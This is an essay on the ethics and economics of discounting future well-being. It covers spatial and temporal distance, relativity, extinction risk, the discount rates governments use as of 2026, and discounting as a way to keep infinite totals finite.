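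Hartford thinks that distance affects blame rather than wrongness. She considers several possible reasons why nearness seems important, including personal relationships, the power to help and how noticeable the need is. Relationships and the power to help do matter morally, but they often fail to separate near cases from far ones, since the child in the pond is a stranger and a donation can work from anywhere. On her view, someone who walks past a drowning child shows less concern for others than someone who deletes an email asking for $50 to save a child in Yemen. The first person may deserve more blame even if both acts are equally wrong. Similarly, a minister who ignores deaths 400 years away may be less callous than one who ignores a death this year. That would affect how we judge the ministers, but not which waste store either of them should seal.

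### Whether time is like space

Joseph Heath, among others, disputes the argument's second premise. In *Climate Ethics* (2017), he argues that the standard objections to time preference are much weaker than philosophers suppose, and that a rate of zero, taken literally, has absurd or extremely radical implications. His later chapter, *Positive Social Time Preference*, has the same aim, and Lloyd cites it for a separate reply to the analogy with space.

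A zero discount rate is more demanding over time than over space, because resources can grow over time but don't grow by being moved abroad. If we invest £100 at 5%, it becomes about £13,000 in a century, whereas £100 carried a hundred miles is still £100. Equal concern for people everywhere requires the rich to give a great deal to the poor, but the reason to give weakens as the poor become better off. If we are equally concerned for people at all times, a poor generation can have to save for richer ones, as in Arrow's examples, because the returns are so large. This again supports limiting sacrifice rather than giving less weight to later well-being.

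Temkin (2019), in *Neutrality and the Relations between Different Possible Locations of the Good*, finds a difference that points the other way. He imagines four civilisations in four distant galaxies, each lasting a thousand years, and compares two versions with the same number of people and the same quality of life. If the civilisations all exist at the same time, with only empty space beyond them, the emptiness hardly bothers him. If they exist one after another, and the universe is empty forever after the fourth, he finds this very bad. He thinks our civilisation should make significant sacrifices to prevent that final emptiness, even if it will itself die out after the first thousand years.

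Temkin concludes that it is good in itself for many different times to contain flourishing lives, and much less important for many different places to contain them. He admits that the reactions behind this view hardly amount to an argument, and they may have other explanations. For example, we are used to thinking of most of space as empty, but an end to all life sounds like a loss. If he is right, the analogy between space and time fails in a way that gives the far future extra importance, which doesn't support discounting it.

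Temkin also describes two infinite worlds that rank differently depending on whether we compare them time by time or place by place. Each contains one person at every whole-number level of well-being, positive and negative. In the first world, the person at level n lives at time n and in place n. In the second, which contains entirely different people, the person at level n lives at time n + 1 and in place n − 1. At time 5, the first world has someone at level 5 and the second has someone at level 4. But in place 5, the first has someone at level 5 and the second has someone at level 6. The first world is better at every time and worse in every place. Temkin judges it better overall because he gives priority to times.

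#### The man on the moon

Lloyd needs a difference that favours people who live sooner. He looks for it in his idea that each person has a region of moral concern, which covers whatever that person can still influence.

Suppose a woman can save one of two people who will otherwise die at noon tomorrow, one next door and one on another continent. She can influence both of them by noon, so she can now influence, if only through them, anything that either could influence after noon. The region she can influence therefore contains the whole of each of theirs. Their regions are the same size and shape, so hers overlaps equally with both, and she has no special reason to save the person next door. Only a difference in time, as between the two towns in the bunker case, makes the overlaps unequal, so Lloyd can discount the duty to save people for distance in time without discounting it for distance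 in space.

He finds an exception in what he calls spooky duties, which concern events that affect someone's interests without physically affecting the person. Some philosophers think that destroying an artist's work after her death makes her life worse, because it reduces the value of the time she spent on it. If so, we might owe something to a distant artist as she is now, even though no signal from us could reach her now. Our region overlaps less with hers than with the region of an artist next door, so our duty to her would be weaker.

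The effect is tiny on the scale of human affairs. Lloyd compares a man on the moon now, about 1.3 light-seconds away, with his next-door neighbour four seconds from now. Lloyd's region overlaps more with the region of the man on the moon than with the neighbour's. In his diagrams, which simplify space to one dimension, the moon's distance reduces the overlap as much as a delay of about 0.6 seconds does. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that delay would weaken a duty by about one part in five billion.

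This is a good answer to the charge that anyone who discounts for time must also discount for space, but not to the complaint about arbitrariness, which depends on whether overlapping regions matter morally at all. The geometry may also rule out less than it appears to, since Lloyd believes a modified version of his framework could support a stronger spatial discount.

### Clocks that disagree

Lloyd's regions come from the theory of relativity, which is also the source of an objection to discounting for time. The economist Tyler Cowen tried out this objection in *The economics of relativity* (2006), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, and developed it a year later. According to relativity, how much time passes between two events depends on the path a clock takes between them. If a ship travels at speed v and returns, its clock records only √(1 − v²/c²) of the time that passes on Earth,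 where c is the speed of light. At 99% of the speed of light this fraction is about 0.141, so accurate clocks would record ten years aboard the ship and about 71 years on Earth.

Suppose that an astronaut will break a leg when the ship lands. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the injury's weight is 0.905 if ten years have passed since the launch and 0.494 if 71 years have passed. The rate alone does not determine which weight is correct.

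Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, imagines a more extreme voyage, whose crew return millions of years later having hardly aged. He asks whether the people launching the ship should leave out the fuel for a safe landing because the deaths would come so late. If they should not, he asks how the crew differ from anyone else who will be alive then. He finds it odd that people's well-being should count for less the faster they travel, and suggests thinking of the universe as a four-dimensional block in which neither distance in space nor distance in time reduces value.

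The example may be persuasive partly because of special obligations. The people who launch the ship send the crew into danger and have presumably promised to bring them home, which could explain why they owe the crew more than they owe strangers born a million years from now. The broken leg example avoids this complication because it concerns only how much an injury counts.

The objection applies to discounts that treat the passage of time as important in itself. It doesn't affect a discount for kinship, which depends on how closely people are related, not on how much time has passed for them. A government that uses δ as a practical proxy can measure time by Earth's clock, since an astronaut who spends six months on the International Space Station ages only about five thousandths of a second less than people on the ground.

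A theory of value needs a reason to prefer Earth's clock to the ship's. Observers moving at high speed relative to one another can even disagree about which of two events happened first, if light could not travel from one event to the other. They could then disagree about which of two equal deaths is worse, even if they use the same constant δ, so the complaint about the judge's standpoint returns. Cosmologists have a standard clock for the whole universe, which measures time since the Big Bang for observers who move with the general expansion of space. Using it would settle the disagreement, but a discounter would have to explain why the value of a life depends on the average motion of the galaxies.

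#### Using someone's own clock

A discounter could instead measure the delay on the clock of the person who benefits or suffers. The astronaut's broken leg would then have a weight of 0.905. If a ground crew member who had waited on Earth for all 71 years broke a leg at the same moment and in the same place, that injury would have a weight of 0.494. It is hard to accept such different weights for two equally painful injuries. The method also cannot be applied to people born after the launch, who had no clock running when the decision was made.

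Measuring time by the decision-maker's own clock avoids that gap. But a planner could then nearly double the weight given to everyone's well-being on Earth 71 years later by boarding the ship, without making anyone's life better.

The result is less strange when the impatience concerns only the traveller's own affairs. Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008) describes leaving a penny in a savings account, taking a very fast flight and coming back a billionaire. In effect, people could lower their time preference by spending money on fuel. On the ten-year voyage, £100 at 2% interest would grow to about £407, a return of 15% a year by the traveller's clock. She has good reason to care how long the wait feels to her, but that doesn't affect how much anyone else's injury matters.

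#### Using the interval between events

Relativity also supplies a measure on which all observers agree, called the interval. For an event t years from now and d light-years away, it is √(t² − d²) years, the time a clock would record if it travelled from here to the event at a steady speed. The landing happens on Earth, so d is zero, the interval is 71 years, and the astronaut and the ground crew get the same weight of 0.494. A discounter who uses intervals can tell Cowen that the returning crew count as much as everyone else alive at the time.

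The drawback is that distance in space now offsets distance in time. *Moral relativity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to Polaris, which is about 440 light-years away. A light signal sent in 2024 would reach the star in 2464, and the spacetime interval between its sending and its arrival is zero. In 2024, an injury there in 2464 would therefore have counted as much as an immediate injury on Earth, whereas an injury on Earth in 2464 would have had about one-eightieth of the weight at a discount rate of 1% a year. If life were spread evenly through space, most of the weight would go to events in remote places that our light could only just reach in time.

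The astronauts' weights also change strangely on the way home. Halfway through the voyage, the ship is about 35 light-years from Earth and five years have passed aboard. The interval since the launch is also five years, so an injury then has a weight of 0.951. Over the next five years aboard, the weight falls to 0.494, as if the crew's well-being were discounted at 14% a year by their own clock, although nothing has changed for them except their direction of travel.

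If an event is too far away for light to reach in time, t² − d² is negative, so the interval is not a real number. Someone who is only deciding what to do can ignore such events, because nobody here can affect them. A theory that ranks whole outcomes would still need some other way to weight them.

Lloyd leaves the relativity objection for later work, but his regions suggest a partial answer. If one person can still influence another, the second person's region lies inside the first's, and all observers agree that it does. Lloyd could use this to order people without choosing a clock, and the astronaut and the ground crew would count equally at the landing because their regions would be the same. But to set a discount rate, he would still need a measure of how much regions overlap, which he lacks.

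## Discounting as a stand-in for extinction risk and uncertainty

Someone who thinks that time itself never reduces value can still give well-being less weight the later it occurs, because the people who would enjoy it may never exist. In a calculation, this declining weight can look exactly like a discount rate. Sidgwick allowed for such weighting when he made an exception for the greater uncertainty of later effects.

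### Survival as a discount factor

Suppose humanity has the same chance M of ending in each year, given that it has survived so far. This is the hazard rate. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − M, the chance of surviving two is (1 − M)², and the chance of surviving t years is (1 − M)^t. Let uₜ be the total well-being people would have in year t if humanity lasted that long, and count the years after extinction as zero. The expected total is then

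(1 − M)u₁ + (1 − M)²u₂ + (1 − M)³u₃ + …

A planner who was certain of humanity's survival but discounted at a pure rate δ would use the weights 1/(1+δ)^t. A planner with a pure rate of zero who weighted the future only by the extinction hazard M would use the same weights if δ = M/(1 − M), which is almost equal to M when the hazard is small. But if both learned that humanity would certainly survive for another thousand years, the second planner would give those years full weight, while the first would keep discounting them as before.

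Stern discounts well-being by 0.1% a year, solely to account for the risk of extinction. This rate implies about a 90% chance that humanity survives a century and a 37% chance that it survives a millennium. As Greaves explains, it covers only extinction from causes other than climate change, and Stern added 1.3% for economic growth to reach his consumption discount rate of 1.4%.

The figure is a judgement, and others have made very different ones. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, takes it to mean roughly a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, which he says is not unusual among people who worry about such risks. The astronomer Martin Rees gave humanity only even odds of surviving the century. (Mintz-Woo converts those odds into 0.42% a year, but over the 81 years from 2019 to 2100 they require about 0.85%.)

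Parfit's waste stores example shows that a plausible risk of extinction justifies little discounting over a few centuries. Parfit stipulated that the predictions were certain, so his version has no uncertainty to discount for. Suppose instead that the southern store will kill a million people in 400 years only if humanity still exists. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, the expected number of deaths is about 670,000, so the government should still seal the southern store. The risk would have to be about 3.4% a year to bring the expected number below one, and humanity would then have only a 3% chance of lasting a century.

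### An impartial choice when humanity may end

William Vickrey and John Harsanyi independently proposed a test of impartiality in which a planner chooses as if she had an equal chance of being each person. With N people, each chance is 1/N. If the number of people is infinite, the chances can't be equal, because they must sum to 1 and an endless sum of equal chances is either infinite or zero. A similar difficulty with endless futures led Koopmans to a discounted sum.

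The economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal discussed a version that allows for extinction. Let σₜ be the chance that humanity survives long enough for generation t to exist, and nₜ the number of people that generation would contain. The planner gives everyone the same chance, ν, of being the person she becomes, on condition that their generation exists. A member of generation t then has an overall chance of νσₜ. All these chances must add up to 1:

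ν(σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + …) = 1

The sum in brackets is the expected number of people who will ever live. If it is finite, ν is 1 divided by that number, and the planner does best by her own standards if she multiplies each generation's total well-being by σₜ and maximises the sum. If the expected population is infinite, no value of ν satisfies the equation and the test gives no result.

Well-being must also have an upper and a lower limit, or its expected total could be infinite. Suppose the population is constant and the extinction hazard is 0.1% a year, but average well-being rises by 0.2% a year without limit. Each year then contributes about 1.001 times as much to the expected total as the year before, so the total is infinite even though the expected population is finite.

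The chance of survival also has to approach zero. If there were even a 1% chance that humanity would never end, every later generation would have at least a 1% chance of existing, and the expected population would be infinite unless generations shrank fast enough. The weight on the long-run term in Chichilnisky's criterion could then naturally represent the chance that humanity never ends.

The derivation shows that a planner can use declining weights without preferring earlier people, but not that an impartial planner has to use these particular weights. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether humanity ends after 10 billion people or after 100 billion. Under the method above, the planner is twice as likely to be any given one of the first 10 billion as any given later person, because the later people have only a 50% chance of existing. But she could instead imagine that the coin lands first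 and that she then has an equal chance of being anyone who lives. She would then be eleven times as likely to be a given early person as a given later one. This alternative makes her care about the average well-being of whoever lives, whereas the original method makes her care about the expected total, so someone who accepts the original method has already favored totals over averages.

#### When population outgrows the hazard

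If population would grow by a fraction n each year for as long as humanity survives, the expected population in year t is today's population multiplied by

[(1 − M)(1 + n)]^t

The sum over all years is finite only if (1 − M)(1 + n) is less than 1. At Stern's hazard, this requires population growth below about 0.1% a year. With growth of 0.05%, the expected number of person-years equals about 2,000 years at today's population, compared with about 1,000 with no growth. With growth of 0.2%, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years but would then be 7.4 times as numerous, so the expected population is 2.7 times today's and still rising. The sum is also infinite if (1 − M)(1 + n) is exactly 1, because every future year adds the same expected number of people.

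No population on one planet can grow by a constant percentage forever. Even people spreading through space at a limited speed would fill a volume that grows only with the cube of time, and a constant yearly risk of extinction would eventually outweigh that growth. But settling many distant places might also lower that risk. If the risk fell towards zero quickly enough, the chance of survival would level off above zero and the expected population could be infinite after all.

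### Why uncertainty lowers the effective rate over time

Nobody knows the annual risk of extinction. Suppose a planner thinks it is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. She needs to average the chances of survival at the two rates, because using the average rate of 0.55% would understate humanity's chance of surviving over long periods.

| Years ahead | Chance of survival at 0.1% | Chance of survival at 1% | Average chance | Effective yearly rate |
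|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.9945 | 0.55% |
| 100 | 0.905 | 0.366 | 0.635 | 0.45% |
| 1,000 | 0.368 | 0.00004 | 0.184 | 0.17% |
| 10,000 | 0.000045 | almost 0 | 0.000023 | 0.11% |

If a planner gives equal credence to annual extinction hazards of 0.1% and 1%, the effective discount rate is the constant hazard that would give the same average chance of survival. Over a thousand years it is about 0.17%, because almost all of that average comes from the possibility that the hazard is low. Using the mean hazard of 0.55% instead would make the weight about 46 times too small. Survival is also evidence about the hazard. If humanity is still here in a century, the planner should raise her credence in the lower hazard from 50% to about 71%.

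In 1998, Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in consumption discount rates. According to Greaves, he averaged the discount factors that different possible rates would produce and showed that the effective rate falls over time towards the lowest of those rates. He later applied the method to the opinions of 2,160 economists.

In 2004 Christian Gollier pointed out that averaging future values instead of present values gives the opposite result. Suppose the rate for the next century will be either 1% or 5%, with equal probability. Averaging what £1 a century from now is worth today gives an effective rate of about 1.7%, while averaging what £1 today would grow to in a century gives about 4.3%. Greaves thinks we should go back to expected well-being, since an extra pound may do more good in the circumstances that produce one rate than in those that produce the other. Most participants in the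 debate now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, but they disagree about why and under what conditions it holds. Survival probabilities don't raise this puzzle, because they are already the weights in an expected total.

A falling rate can make a planner reverse her decisions, as happened to the planner whose concern for later lives fell to a minimum. Uncertainty about the hazard need not have this effect. To compare a benefit in year 500 with one in year 520, she needs only the chance that humanity will survive to year 520 if it reaches year 500. She will get the same answer in year 400 as today if she revises her estimate of the hazard to reflect humanity's survival until then. A government that starts each new appraisal at the highest rate on the same falling schedule ignores that evidence and may reverse its decisions.

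Some philosophers would average over moral uncertainty as well. If someone gives equal credence to a δ of zero and a δ of 1%, averaging the weights means that future well-being, however distant, always gets at least half the weight of present well-being. Greaves notes that others think moral uncertainty is irrelevant to what we should do, or that we should follow the view we find most likely. Averaging also assumes that a unit of well-being today has the same importance on both views, which a critic may question.

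### Events that a model leaves out

Mintz-Woo extends the argument from extinction to any event that would make the choice between policies irrelevant. Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a sea wall, using a model of floods and the economy that leaves out supervolcanoes. An eruption may end humanity before the wall is needed. If the wall has no effect on the chance of an eruption, and the world after an eruption would be equally good with or without the wall, then the possibility of an eruption adds the same amount to the expected value of both options. The government can ignore that amount and multiply each of the wall's benefits by the chance that no such event has happened by then.

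Both conditions matter. A plague might be just as likely whatever a government does about the climate, but it would kill more people if the chosen policy had led to a larger population. It would therefore affect the comparison between policies, so Mintz-Woo would not include it in the discount rate.

For climate policy, he started with Stern's 0.1% for extinction. He added 0.01% for the chance that humanity leaves Earth and another 0.01% for the chance that people stay but live in ways the climate no longer affects, such as in sealed settlements, which brought the total to 0.12%. He considered the chance that AI would transform the future negligible and dismissed surveys in which experts expected human-level AI within decades. Progress since 2019 has made that dismissal hard to defend. He did accept that fast technological change could make the smaller terms much larger.

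He also hoped that a small positive rate would protect people today from excessive demands. But at 0.12%, an endless and unchanging future is still worth about 830 years of the present, so the rate offers little protection.

Mintz-Woo agrees with Parfit that a life is worth the same whenever someone lives it, but denies that this rules out his discount rate. He compares the rate to a bet that pays £10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. We can value the bet at £5 even though it never pays £5, and in the same way we can give a future person's well-being less weight without believing that she matters less. Parfit could still object that the rate misstates our moral view, but Mintz-Woo replies that it doesn't express one. It only sets how much a future cost counts in present terms, and the cost has its full value when it occurs. Mintz-Woo also answers Broome's objection that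 discounting gives ancient wars more weight than modern ones. He says we discount the future because we are unsure how our choices will affect it, and we have no such uncertainty about the past.

Broome would rather list the possible scenarios with their probabilities and values, since this shows plainly what the discount is for. Mintz-Woo agrees that a complete calculation would be ideal, but thinks critics overlook that his method spares the planner from deciding how good or bad extinction is. This is an advantage when she is choosing between two sea walls, but it means the method can't be used to evaluate policies that change the likelihood of extinction.

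Simon Caney rejects discounting for risk, at least where human rights are at stake, and says it makes no difference whether a harm has a probability of 100% or 85%. This might be a reasonable demand if a government could respond fully to every threat. But if it must choose between preventing a certain death and preventing an 85% chance of an equally bad one, it has good reason to prevent the certain death.

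#### Influence that washes out

The philosopher Christian Tarsney has also suggested that our influence on the far future may disappear even if humanity survives. Suppose a reform improves a country's courts, but each year there is a 0.5% chance that a revolution or later reform leaves them as they would have been without it. After 500 years, the original reform has about an 8% chance of still making a difference. Including Stern's hazard lowers this to about 5%.

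The mathematics is the same as before, but the discount factor now measures how long our effects last. People living in 500 years matter as much as people living today, though reforming the courts now is less likely to help them. How quickly effects fade also depends on the act. Buried waste that stays dangerous for ten thousand years may affect people long after the effects of any legal reform have disappeared.

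### The rates governments use in 2026

Government discount rates combine several of these considerations with others unrelated to survival. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (February 2026) set the rate at 3.5% for the first 30 years. Of this, 0.5% was for pure time preference, which it described as society's impatience, and 1% was for catastrophic risk, which it described as an allowance for unpredictable events that appraisals normally leave out. The rate fell to 3% after 30 years and to 2.5% after 75. It gave uncertainty about the future values of the rate's components as the reason, which is close to Weitzman's argument.

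Besides extinction, the Treasury's 1% for catastrophic risk covered natural disasters unconnected with a project and included a small premium because projects tend to pay off most when people are already well off. If the whole 1% were an annual chance of extinction, humanity would have a 63% chance of ending within a century.

For projects lasting more than 50 years, the guidance also told officials to repeat the calculation without pure time preference. It cited Stern's conclusion that such a preference is not ethically defensible when a project transfers significant wealth irreversibly from the future to the present. At the standard rates, a benefit of £1 million a century from now is worth about £51,000 today. Removing pure time preference raises that to about £77,000.

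Parashuraman reported for Reuters on 4 September 2026 that the Treasury would cut the headline rate to 3%, the figure Freeman and Groom had recommended. Freeman and Groom kept the 1% for risk, but only as a premium for benefits that tend to arrive in good times. For projects that help most in a crisis, such as preparations for a pandemic, they recommended subtracting half a percentage point instead of adding one, which gives a rate of 1.5%. They also recommended ending the second calculation without pure time preference. Officials would instead publish the undiscounted benefits for each period, so that people could debate fairness between generations separately.

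Their case for a falling rate comes from British consumption data for 1830 to 2025. The possibility that growth will settle at a persistently lower level reduced the rate by 0.75 percentage points over a century and changed it little after that. Ordinary ups and downs in growth were too brief and too small to lower the rate much.

In the United States, Circular A-4 tells federal agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of regulations. Its 2003 version uses discount rates of 7% for effects on private investment and 3% for effects on consumption. In November 2023 the White House budget office replaced both rates with 2%, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell described a long-term schedule of rates falling from 2% for effects up to 2079 to 1.1% for effects between 2164 and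 2172.

President Trump's Executive Order 14192 revoked the revision and restored the 2003 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. OIRA, the office that reviews federal regulations, also uses 7% to compare the costs of rules that take effect in different years. In its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, an ongoing cost of $200 million that begins in 2027 counts as $163 million in 2024 terms. OMB publishes another set of rates each year under Circular A-94, but these do not apply to regulatory analysis or to the costs and benefits of public investment (OMB 2026). Agencies use them for narrower tasks, such as deciding whether to lease or buy.

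| Guidance | Discount rate on goods | Value today of 1 million a century from now |
|---|---|---|
| Green Book, February 2026 | 3.5%, falling to 3% and then 2.5% | about 51,000 |
| Freeman and Groom's recommendation | 3%, falling to 2.5% and then 2.25% | about 78,000 |
| Circular A-4, 2003 version, consumption | 3% | about 52,000 |
| Circular A-4, 2003 version, investment | 7% | about 1,150 |
| Circular A-4, 2023 version, revoked | 2%, falling later to 1.1% | at least 138,000 |

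The 7% rate is an opportunity cost, based on private returns. The British government used the same approach until 2003, when, according to HM Treasury, it switched to a rate meant to reflect society's preferences. A 7% return does not measure the chance that people will exist in a century, and hardly anybody believes humanity faces a 7% chance of extinction every year.

### When the proxy misleads

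A constant discount rate is a poor substitute for an extinction risk that changes over time. Suppose the risk is 0.5% a year for the next century, while people learn to control dangerous technologies, and 0.01% a year after that. Humanity then has about a 55% chance of surviving a thousand years. A planner who used 0.5% throughout would put the chance at 0.7% and give well-being a thousand years from now about one eightieth of the weight it should have. A constant rate could also give the far future too much weight, since new technologies may bring greater dangers than the old ones, and the sun will eventually become too hot for life on Earth.

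A discount rate that stands in for a hazard can also discount outcomes that the hazard doesn't affect. Human extinction would end the benefits of a school but not the suffering of wild animals, so a planner who cares about animals needs a separate estimate of how long they will survive. Similarly, a railway may be less useful in eighty years because people may have better ways to travel, but that doesn't reduce the expected deaths from leaking waste. A single allowance for every kind of risk would discount both at the same rate. HM Treasury warned that its standard rates might not suit aid projects, because growth and the chance of catastrophe differ between countries.

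A higher chance of catastrophe should increase the value of some projects' future benefits. A store of seeds that would help survivors rebuild farming after a disaster is worth almost nothing if the disaster never comes. If the yearly chance of such a disaster doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the store's expected benefit over the next few decades nearly doubles. But a planner who adds the extra 0.1 percentage points to the discount rate will conclude that the store has become less valuable. Freeman and Groom's lower rate for projects that help in a crisis partly corrects this, though a single rate cannot fit both a seed store and a flood barrier.

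The error is greatest when the policy changes the chance of extinction, as efforts to reduce the risk from AI are meant to do. Suppose a policy permanently lowers the yearly chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.09%, and every year that humanity survives contains the same amount of well-being as the present one. The expected future grows from 999 such years to 1,110. A planner who discounts both options at 0.1% treats the chance of extinction as fixed, so she misses the entire gain of 111 years.

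## Discounting as a way to keep the total finite

If humanity is sure to end eventually, a planner can usually add up its expected future well-being without any pure discount. But the universe as a whole may contain infinitely many people whatever happens to us, and the sum of their well-being would then be infinite or undefined. Someone who thinks later lives matter as much as present ones might still accept a discount rate just to make the total finite.

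### Infinitarian paralysis

Bostrom starts from cosmology. Observations suggest that space is infinite, at least if it has the simplest overall shape, and that it contains infinitely many planets. Each planet has some chance of producing intelligent life, so there are almost certainly infinitely many people, of whom infinitely many are happy and infinitely many miserable. The argument then runs:

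1. The value of a world is the sum of the values of its parts, such as lives or experiences.
2. The world contains infinitely many good parts and infinitely many bad ones, each at least as large as some fixed amount.
3. Anything we do adds or removes only a finite amount of value.
4. A finite change leaves an infinite total as it was.
5. So nothing we do makes the world better or worse.

On this reasoning, ending world hunger would be no better than causing a famine. Bostrom concludes that any theory with this implication must be repaired or rejected.

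If a world contains infinitely many lives worth +1 and infinitely many worth −1, the total isn't even a definite infinity, because it depends on the order in which we add them. Adding every life in the order (1 + 1 − 1) + (1 + 1 − 1) + … gives positive infinity, since each bracket comes to 1. Adding the same lives in the order (1 − 1 − 1) + (1 − 1 − 1) + … gives negative infinity, since each bracket comes to −1.

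Doubting that the world is infinite doesn't solve the problem, because even a small chance that it is makes the expected total infinite or undefined whatever we do. Using average well-being instead of the total doesn't solve it either, because a finite improvement spread over infinitely many people leaves the average unchanged.

### Why a discount for time is not enough

A discounter changes the first premise and treats the value of a world as a weighted sum in which remote parts count for less. Bostrom distinguishes a discount that belongs to "fundamental axiology" from one that is a "merely practically convenient proxy", and says that people often view the first with great suspicion. This distinction is a problem for anyone who discounts only to get a finite total. A government that uses δ as a proxy for extinction risk could replace it with a better estimate of the risk. But if the undiscounted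 total doesn't exist, the discounted total can't be an approximation to it. So a discount needed to make the total finite seems to have to be part of the theory of value itself.

The discount would also have to apply to space. If infinitely many people are alive now, a discount for time leaves every one of them at full weight. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, make the same point, and add that even if space is finite, a discount for time works only if there is a limit to how much value each moment can contain. Most people find a discount for space much harder to accept than one for time.

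As arithmetic, a spatial discount works well. Suppose that no cubic light-year contains more than v units of value, and that value at distance r from us has a weight of e^(−kr). A thin shell at that distance has an area of 4πr², so the weighted total for the whole of infinite space is at most

v × ∫ 4πr²e^(−kr) dr = 8πv/k³

with r running from zero to infinity. The shells grow with the square of the distance, but the weight falls exponentially and eventually falls faster than the shells grow. If k is 1% per light-year, infinite space counts for as much as an undiscounted ball with a radius of about 182 light-years. Discounting an endless future at rate δ as well multiplies the limit by 1/δ, which leaves it finite.

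A finite total isn't enough to prevent paralysis, as another of Bostrom's proposals shows. Instead of discounting for distance, we could say that extra well-being adds less value the more well-being a world already contains. If U units of well-being were worth 1 − e^(−U), for example, no world could be worth more than 1. But a world with infinite well-being would already be worth exactly 1, so saving a life would add nothing. Discounting for distance avoids this because each life keeps a fixed positive weight, however small.

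### Value that grows faster than its weight shrinks

Bostrom's other objection is that for any discount we choose, some possible world still has an infinite total. Let the weights on successive locations be w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, all above zero, and imagine a world with 1/w₁ units of value at the first location, 1/w₂ at the second, and so on. Every location then contributes exactly 1, so the weighted total is infinite. If δ is 1%, for example, the total is infinite when well-being grows by 1% a year forever. A steeper discount only raises the growth rate needed. The discounter could set the weight to zero beyond some distance, but Bostrom thinks that such an "ethics-free zone" would make a travesty of a theory that is supposed to count everyone's good. Even this cutoff would not guarantee a finite total if a single location could have infinite value.

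The discounter might reply that such worlds are impossible because there is a limit to the value at any one location. Perhaps a momentary experience can be only so pleasant. *On infinite ethics*, an essay on LessWrong, considers this reply while discussing a scheme that gives more weight to locations that are easier for a computer to specify. The essay calls the reply a dodge, because philosophers who write about infinite worlds freely discuss ones in which value rises without limit. But a limit on value, unlike a choice of discount rate, might be a fact about the world.

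In *What is the upper limit of value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that the value humanity can create is finite. If the world economy grew by 2% a year, it would be 10^860 times its present size after 100,000 years. Since nothing travels faster than light, people could by then have settled little more than our galaxy. Sandberg and Manheim imagine that all the galaxy's mass is turned into about 4 × 10^40 people, each producing $1 million of value a year. Over 100,000 years, this amounts to an average return of about 0.08% a year on everything humanity could invest today. Even if each person produced 10^100 dollars a year, the return would be about 0.3%.

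In the longer run, the amount of matter within reach can grow no faster than the cube of time. Sandberg and Manheim argue that a given amount of matter can hold only a finite amount of information and therefore of value. Any constant discount rate eventually outpaces cubic growth. If value in year t were t³, its total discounted at rate δ would be 6/δ⁴, which is large but finite. Slow growth also removes one reason for high discount rates on goods in the very distant future, because investments made now couldn't keep earning high returns.

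*Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) also finds, by a more general argument, that the laws of physics limit how fast anything can grow. But it describes these limits as so generous that very few people would have considered a process that breaks them. Such limits would not ensure that value grows more slowly than a discount shrinks it.

#### A small chance that the physics is wrong

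Critics reply that nobody should be certain of current physics. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The upper limit of value* puts the chance that physics is wrong about these limits at more than 0.1%, and infers that expected value is infinite. If we discount, the new physics would also have to allow value to grow at least as fast as its weight shrinks. But any probability of that above zero would still make the expected value infinite.

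Sandberg and Manheim answer that later theories have usually refined earlier ones, and have tended to discover new limits instead of removing old ones. They also argue that some probabilities are too small to matter. Their example is Robert, who gives up a certain $1 for a 10^−100 chance of $100 billion. Even if he won, bank statements, newspapers and the word of everyone he knows would not be enough to convince him. They think it is absurd to choose a prize one could never believe one had received. This argument may justify ignoring chances as small as Robert's, but a chance of 0.1% is far larger, and ordinary evidence could easily raise it.

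Discounting can fail to keep the expected total finite even if we are certain that growth will stay below the discount rate. Suppose δ is 1% and growth is equally likely to have any value from zero up to 1%. Measured in multiples of the present year's value, the discounted total is roughly 1/(δ − n), where n is the growth rate. It is 100 with no growth, 1,000 with growth of 0.9%, and 10,000 with growth of 0.99%. Growth rates between 0% and 0.9% add about 230 to the expected total. Those between 0.9% and 0.99% are a tenth as likely but give totals ten times larger, so they add another 230. The same is true of rates between 0.99% and 0.999%, and of each narrower band closer to 1%. The expected total is therefore infinite, even though every possible total is finite. In a 2022 draft of their chapter, Tarsney and Wilkinson suggested that prospects of this general kind may be a greater challenge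 than infinite worlds.

A discount is therefore both needed and enough to keep the total finite only in some cases, such as an endless future in which every year contains the same amount of well-being. If Sandberg and Manheim are right, the total value we can affect is finite even without a discount. If value can grow exponentially forever, a low discount rate doesn't make the total finite.

### Making the rate ever smaller

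Someone who discounts only to get a finite total has no reason to prefer a rate of 1% to 0.1%, or to a billionth of a percent, because any positive rate makes the total finite in an endless and unchanging future. Their decisions therefore shouldn't depend on which rate they pick. We can test this by making the rate, δ, smaller and smaller, and accepting a verdict only if it eventually stops changing.

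Suppose a project costs 10 units of well-being now and yields 1 unit a year forever, starting next year. The benefits are worth 1/δ.

| Pure discount rate (δ) | Value of the benefits | Value after subtracting the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | −5 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 |
| 5% | 20 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 90 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 990 |

The project is worthwhile at every rate below 10%, so it passes the test. A planner who rejects it at 20% can't claim to be discounting only to keep the total finite. Nor can a government that uses 5% to choose between Parfit's two waste stores, because at every rate below about 3.5% the million deaths in 400 years count for more than the single death now.

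Arrow's perpetual investment shows how much the test rules out. At a discount rate of 1% per generation, the later gains count for only a tenth of the first generation's loss, so Arrow could use that rate to protect the first generation. At rates below 0.1%, the gains outweigh the loss. The protection depends on the size of the discount, so it needs its own moral defence, such as a limit on what one generation owes.

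The test also has uncomfortable results when the benefits are uncertain. As δ shrinks, 1 unit a year forever becomes worth more than any finite amount, and so does a one-in-a-trillion chance of it. A planner who follows the test must therefore accept any finite loss for even the smallest chance of an endless benefit. A planner who finds this absurd could choose a larger δ, but would then have to give up the claim that the rate is only a device.

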